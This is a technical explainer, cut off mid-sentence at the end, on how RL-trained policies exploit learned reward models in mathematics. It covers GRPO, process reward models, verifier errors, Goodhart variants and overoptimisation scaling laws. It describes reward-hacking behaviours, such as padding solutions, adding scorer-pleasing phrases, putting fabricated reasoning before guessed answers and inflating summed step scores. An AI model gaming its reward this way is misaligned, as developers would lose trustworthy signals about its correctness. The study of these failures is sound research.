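# How policies exploit learned reward models in mathematical and structured-output tasks

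## What is a learned reward model, and what does it mean to hack one?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another model. It is called "learned" because developers fit it to examples of good and bad outputs. They then use its scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored highly. The language model being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over the outputs it might write for a given problem. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which is whatever the developers want. In mathematics, that is a correct answer or a sound solution.

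Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains proxy reward through outputs that do not earn the true reward. A policy trained on mathematics may learn to pad its solutions, write mathematical-sounding phrases or return an almost empty reply if the reward model scores these outputs highly. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) dates the use of reward models in language-model training to around 2022, when developers began to tune models on human preferences between pairs of responses. Reward models for reasoning put more weight on whether the argument is correct.

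### The training loop

In each training cycle, the policy generates several solutions to a problem, which differ because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. The reward model scores the solutions. An update algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next cycle uses the updated policy and new problems. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports training a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model this way on about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled solutions to each.

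A raw score says little by itself, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. The update algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two common algorithms, trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the score the policy should expect, and reinforces outputs according to how far they beat the prediction. It also clips each update so that the policy cannot change much in one go. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes PPO expensive in memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. Its baseline is the average score of the solutions sampled for the same problem. If G solutions receive scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

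Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the solution receives this advantage: positive values make the tokens more probable, negative values less.

If four solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.316, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If only the 0.7 solution is correct, and the 0.9 solution is wrong but well presented, the update pushes the wrong solution up twice as hard as the correct one, because correctness affects the advantages only through the scores. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With that reward, the correct solution would receive an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four solutions score the same, every advantage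 is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

Both algorithms usually include a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy, normally its own starting point. KL divergence is given here in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm. *DeepSeekMath* describes this penalty as the standard way to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model. It also tests an iterative version of the loop that retrains the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, because a reward model fitted to the old policy may no longer be good enough to supervise the new one.

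### What the scorers see and return

An outcome reward model takes a problem and a whole solution and returns one number, usually the predicted probability that the final answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one for GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained another language model to predict the mark. The training loss is binary cross-entropy, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], where r is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a solution marked correct and 0 otherwise. Because the marking ignores the reasoning, a solution that reaches the right number by a flawed route is marked correct, a defect that Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge.

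A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it. Labels for steps are harder to get than labels for final answers. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake in each solution, which produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The resulting PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60.

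In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled solution steps without human annotators. From each step, they had a language model finish the problem eight times, and they counted the step as good if at least one attempt reached the reference answer. A softer variant scores the step by the fraction of attempts that do. They scored the whole solution by its lowest step score. These labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer from a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A wrong step can pass if the model later repairs it, and a correct step can fail if the problem is hard. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a scorer whose input is only ordinary language.

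Some scorers also see the reference answer and only have to check whether the policy's answer matches it. A discriminative verifier returns the verdict directly. It is often a language model whose final, next-word prediction layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, and developers train it on labelled examples, much as they train an outcome reward model. A generative verifier writes some text before giving a verdict, and the training program takes the reward from the verdict or from the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes". This verifier may be an off-the-shelf language model given instructions, or one fine-tuned on written judgements from a stronger model. In the comparisons that Liu and colleagues collect, generative scorers usually perform better on unfamiliar material but take more compute to run.

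These categories overlap in practice. For instance, *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) trains a PRM that works as a generative verifier, writing a rationale for each step and then labeling the step valid or invalid.

A rubric judge is a language model that scores a response against a written list of criteria. People, another model, or the judge itself may write the list. The judge checks the criteria one at a time or all at once, and a formula combines the results into a reward. Rubrics are useful where no single standard of quality exists, but Liu and colleagues warn that if the list omits an important requirement, the reward can be misleading even when the written feedback reads well.

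### Why not check the answer by rule?

A rule-based verifier is a program with no learned components. It extracts the final answer from the policy's text, standardizes the notation, compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. Persuasive wording does not affect the score. DeepSeek chose rules over neural reward models for R1's reasoning training. There are still several reasons to use a learned scorer in mathematics.

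One problem with rules is that they reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats. Such a rejection is a false negative; a false positive is a wrong or empty output that the scorer accepts. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured both for four widely used configurations. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejected rewrite is therefore a false negative, and no human has to check it. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they are supposed to handle.

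| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main source of the misses |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3% of misses) |
| Cascade: exact string, then number, then symbolic algebra | 87.3% | Crashes and parsing failures (all misses) |
| math-verify library, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| math-verify library, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

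The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewrites and rejected none of the others. It was also the only configuration to accept answers that were off by one. Its numerical comparison tolerates a difference of one part in ten thousand, so 10,001 passes for 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upwards and none below that.

The audit is a weaker argument for neural scorers than its range of acceptance rates suggests. Most of the misses in both math-verify configurations come from stray spaces and punctuation, and a few lines of code would fix them. Xin also ran no training, and a real policy does not write these variants at the rates used in the test. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic; on the others alone, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. The audit does establish that rule-based programs make quite different errors, and that a training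 run is subject to the errors of whichever program it uses.

Better string handling doesn't help with a problem that has no short answer to match, such as proving a theorem. Most problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, have short answers, but Lightman and colleagues expected that this would not remain true in more complex domains. Even when there is an answer to match, a rule that checks only the answer ignores how the policy reached it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy can then guess the answer and put fabricated reasoning in front of it.

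Learned scorers can also give denser feedback than rules. A rule gives one bit at the end of a solution that may run to thousands of words. On a problem hard enough that every sampled solution fails, all scores are 0 and GRPO has no signal to learn from. Learned scorers can give partial credit, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, and a PRM can credit the steps that were right. Wang, Li and colleagues compared outcome and step scores by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, with PPO. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with an outcome reward model and to 84.1% with step scores; on MATH it rose from 28.6% to 31.3% and 33.0%, respectively. Later work has not settled which is better. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs have a fairly consistent advantage in picking the best of several finished solutions, but a much less clear one in reinforcement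 learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to using PRMs at all, because they let policies game the scoring of individual steps after programmatic checks had removed that problem for final answers. It proposes checking every step with a program, against the declared types of the operations involved. This is feasible only where steps have types to declare, and steps in ordinary mathematical prose do not.

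Machine checking is more feasible for much structured output, which here means output that has to take a certain form, namely proofs, programs, database queries, tool calls (a model's requests to outside software, such as a search engine) and JSON (a text format of named fields and values). Tests can run a program, a database can execute a query, and a parser can confirm that a JSON record contains every required field, although the values in those fields may still be wrong. Learned scorers more often supplement these checks than replace them. Among the systems that Liu and colleagues survey, Reward-SQL adds step scores from a PRM to a reward for query correctness, and o1-Coder does much the same for code that has to pass test cases.

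### When a wrong score becomes a hack

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution whose third step has x at least 5 and at most −5, and y at least 4 and at most −4, which is impossible. The process reward model (PRM) gave this step a score of 0.973, and the solution's final answer was wrong.

Song and colleagues call this reward hacking, but no policy had learned from that score. The example comes from a search procedure in which a language model with fixed parameters proposes next steps, the PRM scores the partial solutions, and only the highest-scoring ones are kept. The PRM made an error, and the search acted on it. A scorer can also be wrong about outputs that no policy ever writes. For example, the cascade in Xin's audit would accept 10,001 in place of 10,000 even if no model ever made that mistake.

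To learn to trigger the error, a policy must also produce the mistaken output at least occasionally during training, and that output must score above the others in its group. GRPO then makes the output more frequent, and after enough updates it can become common. This is reward hacking as defined at the outset.

Even then, the true reward need not fall. Suppose a policy learns to use confident phrasing on problems it cannot solve, while getting better at the rest. It is hacking on the hard problems, but it had no true reward to lose there, so its overall accuracy still rises. Training reaches overoptimisation only when further gains in the proxy reward lower the true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for roughly this situation, in which optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward r̃ while degrading the true reward r*.

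So the same two words can refer to a scorer's mistake, a policy's habit or a loss of accuracy, and each needs different evidence. A single wrong step with a high score is enough to prove the mistake. Showing a habit requires counting how often the policy produces such outputs before and after training. Showing a loss requires measuring the true reward from outside the training loop, using reference answers, human graders or an oracle scorer, which is a more trusted scorer kept out of training for this purpose.

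## Why does optimisation seek out a scorer's mistakes?

An output can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and an algorithm that favours high scores favours both. It can therefore exploit the scorer's mistakes without looking for them, as long as they are among the outputs it compares. The more strongly the algorithm selects for high scores, the more the overrated outputs matter, even if they are very rare overall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

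### A toy case

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest form of selection and involves no training. The policy writes n solutions to a problem, the scorer ranks them, and only the top one is kept.

Suppose that each solution is correct with probability 0.300, and that correct solutions score 0.90. With probability 0.001 the solution is an exploit, a wrong solution that scores 0.99. The remaining solutions, with probability 0.699, are plainly wrong and score 0.10. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the n solutions include at least one correct one and no exploit. The chance of drawing no exploit is 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that every solution is plainly wrong is 0.699ⁿ, so

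accuracy(n) = 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ.

| n | Correct answer wins | Exploit wins | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 96% | 1% | 0.88 |
| 15 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.96 |

Accuracy peaks at n = 16. Up to that point, extra samples mostly help on problems where the policy had not yet found a correct answer. After that, nearly every set of samples already contains a correct answer, and only the exploit can still raise the winning score. The winning score never falls, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice that accuracy had started to drop.

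The best n also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If returning an exploit does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and a plainly wrong answer does no harm, the best n drops from 16 to 10. It can be even lower in practice. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that on coding tasks with an imperfect checker, expected value peaked after very few samples. When the harm was ten times the benefit, the best number of samples was zero for almost all the models.

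### The same case under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this has an exact form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the score of output y and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z for a language model would mean summing over every text it could write, so real training only approximates π*. The formula still gives the direction. For every β of extra score, an output's odds against its rivals grow by a factor of e, about 2.72.

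In the toy case, the exploit starts out 300 times less likely than a correct answer and scores 0.09 higher. The two become equally likely when exp(0.09/β) = 300, which gives β = 0.09 / ln 300 ≈ 0.016.

| β | Correct | Exploit | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.8% | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 1.2 |
| 0.02 | 77% | 23% | 2.0 |
| 0.016 | about 50% | about 50% | 3.4 |
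| 0.01 | 4% | 96% | 6.6 |

Weakening the penalty helps until β falls to about 0.10. The policy then goes from almost always correct to almost always exploiting within a further tenfold reduction in β. The penalty for exploiting is small because a policy that always exploits is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy. If the exploit had been a thousand times rarer at the start, the penalty would only have doubled.

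GRPO can amplify a small scoring error more than the formula suggests, because it rescales the scores within each group. If three solutions score 0.90 and an exploit scores 0.99, the exploit gets an advantage of +1.73. A single correct solution among three wrong ones gets the same advantage under a reward of 1 or 0, even though its lead is 1 rather than 0.09. Even a rare exploit is also likely to be sampled early. With 64 solutions to each of 144,000 questions, as in the DeepSeekMath run, an exploit that worked on every question and started at one in a thousand solutions would appear in about 6% of groups, or nearly 9,000. Once its share reached 1%, it would appear in 47% of groups. Under best-of-n, the policy's rate of producing the exploit doesn't grow, because the policy stays fixed.

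### Goodhart's law and its variants

The toy case is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, dates from 1997. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

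*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Let a solution's score be M = G + ε, where G is its true quality and ε is random error, such as from a scorer that sometimes misreads a digit. If G and ε are independent and normal with equal variance, a solution that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this gap as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless, since a higher score still predicts a better solution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest of the four types to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount to apply to the score.

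In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes outputs outside the range where the scorer's rule was accurate. Suppose that quality, G, depends on the amount of working shown, w, as G = w − 0.02w², and that the scorer's training solutions all have w below 5. Over that range the second term is never more than a tenth of the first, so a scorer that has learned to give the score M = w looks accurate. A policy that keeps raising w improves its solutions until w = 25, then makes them worse, and at w = 50 their quality is zero. The relationship between score and quality can also break down completely. For example, a scorer trained on full solutions has no basis for scoring a near-empty reply, so the score it gives is arbitrary. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues, strong optimisation usually moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality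 dominate the score.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the policy changes a feature that correlated with correctness but doesn't cause it. Suppose half of the scorer's training solutions come from strong students, who are right 90% of the time and write "checking by substitution" in 80% of their solutions. The other half come from weak students, who are right 30% of the time and write the phrase in 20% of theirs. Within each group, solutions with the phrase are no more likely to be right. Over the whole set, solutions with the phrase are correct 78% of the time and solutions without it 42%. A scorer will reward the phrase, and a policy can add it to every solution without getting one more problem right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as a likely example, since informative answers tend to be both longer and better.

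*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the score is M = G + X, where X is the scorer's error, and the agent selects outputs by the product A · X, where A measures the agent's goal. Let A be the number of corners an output cuts, and let X be normal noise around zero, independent of A. Across all outputs, the product is then uncorrelated with A, because cutting more corners lowers the product as often as it raises it. Among the outputs that the scorer rates highly, X tends to be positive, so outputs with a high product tend to cut more corners, and the scorer's selection therefore serves the agent's goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excludes this variant on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warns that its results may not hold once models are capable of them.

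In the toy case, GRPO would reinforce the exploit even in a policy with no representation of the scorer. The exploit could be extremal (a strange output unlike any in the scorer's training data) or causal (a phrase the scorer rewards because it appeared alongside correct answers in training). Training the scorer on more strange outputs would fix an extremal exploit. If the exploit is causal, adding more solutions from the same students would only reinforce the scorer's link between the phrase and correctness.

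### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a better choice of proxy could rule hacking out. Write J̃(π) for the average proxy reward of policy π and J*(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′).

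Going from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are available, some change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, unless the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. A scorer can rank individual solutions correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose a sound solution is worth 1, a solution with one slip 0.5 and a wrong solution 0, and the scorer gives them 1, 0.9 and 0. A policy that always makes one slip then gets a higher proxy reward than a policy that is sound 60% of the time and otherwise wrong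 (0.9 against 0.6), but a lower true reward (0.5 against 0.6).

The theorem does not show that training on a hackable proxy will do harm. In the example, the policy with the highest proxy reward writes only sound solutions, so fully optimising the proxy would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. Narrowing the set of policies helps in some cases. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is a proxy that is unhackable without being a copy of the true reward. Keeping only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy is closer to what training does, but it doesn't help.

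*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a looser standard. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and it defines hacking as optimisation that leaves the policy with less true reward than the base policy had. The two definitions give very different thresholds in the toy case. Going from 16 samples to 17 raises the winning score and lowers accuracy, but accuracy does not fall below its initial 30% until n reaches 1,204. A developer who uses 100 samples has overoptimised, but accuracy is still three times what it would be with one sample.

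### Heavy-tailed errors

The toy exploit could require up to 6.9 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the number of nats needed can fall almost to zero if a scorer's errors are large enough. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0, so enormous values are less rare than under a light-tailed distribution such as the normal.

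If the error makes U heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds the target and whose KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily small. Such a policy raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. These outputs then contribute at least c to the average score, and the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)]. If P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, the divergence is about 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at a threshold of 1,000,000, for the same gain. With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e^(−t), it would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

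Such a policy behaves like its starting point almost all the time, so its true reward hardly changes while its proxy reward can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure is decisive. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

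Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Mathematical tasks fail two of these conditions, because correctness has an upper limit of 1 and a scorer's errors depend on what it is scoring. In the toy case the error is −0.10 on correct answers and +0.99 on exploits, so accuracy collapses even though the scores have almost no tail. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence is the likely reason earlier experiments found overoptimisation even though real reward models look light-tailed.

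"Catastrophic Goodhart" offers limited evidence on real reward models. The Starling 7B reward model's scores for 16,000 short texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The paper also reports a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These were general chat models, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The paper's theorem shows only that catastrophic policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics.

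In mathematics, the scope for exploitation depends heavily on how the scorer's numbers are turned into a reward. A single score between 0 and 1 is bounded, so it cannot be heavy-tailed. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can raise the average score by at most √(K/2), or 0.1 for K = 0.02. This rules out the catastrophic case but not the ordinary one, since the scores in the toy example were also bounded. The product or minimum of a PRM's step scores is bounded too, but their sum is not. Ten steps at 0.95 add up to 9.5 and forty steps at 0.50 add up to 20, so a policy can gain by padding a solution with extra steps. A limit on output length caps the sum, but far above what a genuine solution would score.

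### When more optimisation is safe

Accuracy falls in the toy case because the exploit scores higher than correct answers and the policy can find it by sampling. If the exploit's initial probability were one in a billion, accuracy at n = 1,000 would be 99.9999% instead of 37%. The KL formula is too pessimistic here because it counts every possible output, even those that are never sampled.

Suppose instead that the exploit scores 0.90, exactly like a correct answer. Selection then favours neither, the ratio of exploits to correct answers stays at 1 to 300, and accuracy settles at 99.7% however large n becomes. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 always produces such ties. During training, the ratio can still drift. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracked how often a faulty verifier accepted answers and how often the answers were correct, starting from different shares of exploits. With a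 share of 0.5, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout. With 0.3, correctness began to fall only later. With 0.1, both were still rising when the recording ended, so an exploit that is present from the start does not necessarily take over.

Real scores vary within each class of answer, and the question becomes which class has the longer upper tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for normally distributed scores. Let correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. Small samples favour the higher mean and very large samples favour the wider spread. If correct answers have the wider spread, accuracy eventually approaches 100%, even when their mean is lower and the first few extra samples hurt. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong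 answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at around

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.4, n* is about 23. If the means are 2 apart instead, n* is about 270,000, so a modestly better scorer can raise n* above any practical number of samples.

To see which case is typical, Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, formal olympiad problem sets and programming contests. Correct responses had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, but wrong responses often had the larger variance, the risky combination. Some of the accuracy curves turned down.

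The true reward can change direction more than once as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible courses for it: steady improvement, steady decline, improvement then decline, and decline then improvement. They state that best-of-n never produces more than one turning point. This holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but not in general. If the toy case also included a correct answer that scores 0.999 and appears once in a million samples, accuracy would still peak at 16 samples, then fall to about 1% at 10,000 and return to above 99% at five million.

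The data used to train the scorer also limit how much optimisation can improve true reward. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models a scorer fitted to M pairwise comparisons and a policy allowed to move K nats from its starting point. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide the policy, and moving further risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. Under the paper's bound, going from 3,000 relevant comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about a quarter.

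## How does the gap between score and correctness grow with optimisation?

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need the true reward at many points during optimisation. If the true reward is human judgement, people have to grade new outputs at every point, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by replacing the human graders with a large reward model. Later work still starts from the curves they fitted, although their task was following everyday instructions rather than solving mathematical problems.

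### A large model in place of people

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the gold model, has 6 billion parameters. To make 100,000 comparisons, they sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from a policy and labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the analysis excludes two smaller ones that did little better than chance. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO separately, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and gold scores are measured in standard deviations.

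Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising.

The gold model is also a proxy. The paper shows answers that best-of-n selected, using a 12-million-parameter proxy, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment therefore measures how far optimisation drives a small model's scores away from a larger model's. It cannot detect errors that both models share, and Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out the mismatch between labels and actual human intent.

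### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The fitted curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, as their measure of optimisation. For best-of-n there is an exact formula for the divergence. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the winning outputs:

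KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n among the winners.

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 2.23 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 3,200 | 7.07 | 2.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

At large n, taking ten times as many samples adds only 2.3 nats of divergence. The formula also assumes that no two outputs tie. Ties make the true divergence smaller, which matters in mathematics because many verifiers return only 0 or 1. If such a verifier accepts 30% of the policy's outputs, best-of-n can diverge from the policy by at most log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, regardless of n.

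### The two fitted curves

With R for the gold score, Gao and colleagues found that these forms fit:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy.

Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but under the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. The gain falls to zero at d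 = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

The paper shows the coefficients only in graphs, so the values here are invented to show how sensitive the peaks are to them. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Halving β moves the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples, so in practice best-of-n would never reach it. For reinforcement learning with α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, because the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β.

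The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then sampled up to n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the new gold scores well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and it cannot be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but makes the formula extrapolate substantially worse.

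No formula fitted the proxy scores satisfactorily, though they grow roughly in proportion to d. If the proxy score is about a·d, the gap between proxy and gold is

- best-of-n: (a − α)d + βd²
- reinforcement learning: (a − α)d + βd log d.

The table works this out for best-of-n with α = 1, β = 0.2 and a = 1.2, again invented values.

| n | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
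| 100 | 2.28 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 60,000 | 3.79 | 1.16 | 2.63 |

The gap is already wide while the gold score is still improving, so a wide gap does not show that the gold score has peaked. Gao and colleagues interpret the (a − α)d part as regressional Goodhart, the discount required for any noisy measure. They attribute the β part mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. They did not test this attribution directly, but they argue that normally distributed noise alone would leave the gold score rising with the proxy score, so something else must explain the fall in the gold score.

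KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain or loss in score. Some changes to a policy, such as a different choice of synonyms, add KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two scores at first but reached a higher gold score at its peak.

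### What moves the peak

Larger proxies helped when the training data was fixed at 90,000 comparisons. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. This suggests that a bigger reward model does little for the early gains and mainly delays the decline.

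More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data did not help. The test loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different ones.

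The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and gap. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes and call this part of their work brief.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, the standard precaution against overoptimisation. For a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but the gold score showed no measurable improvement. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, with the same gold score that an unpenalised run had at that point, so it worked like early stopping. Early stopping prevents overoptimisation if training stops before the gold score peaks, but the peak cannot be identified from the proxy score. Gao and colleagues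 warn that the finding may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO's clipping also restrains the policy in every run, with or without the explicit penalty.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what retraining the proxy would achieve. Suppose developers cover a distance d in k equal stages and fit a new proxy before each one. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages add up to

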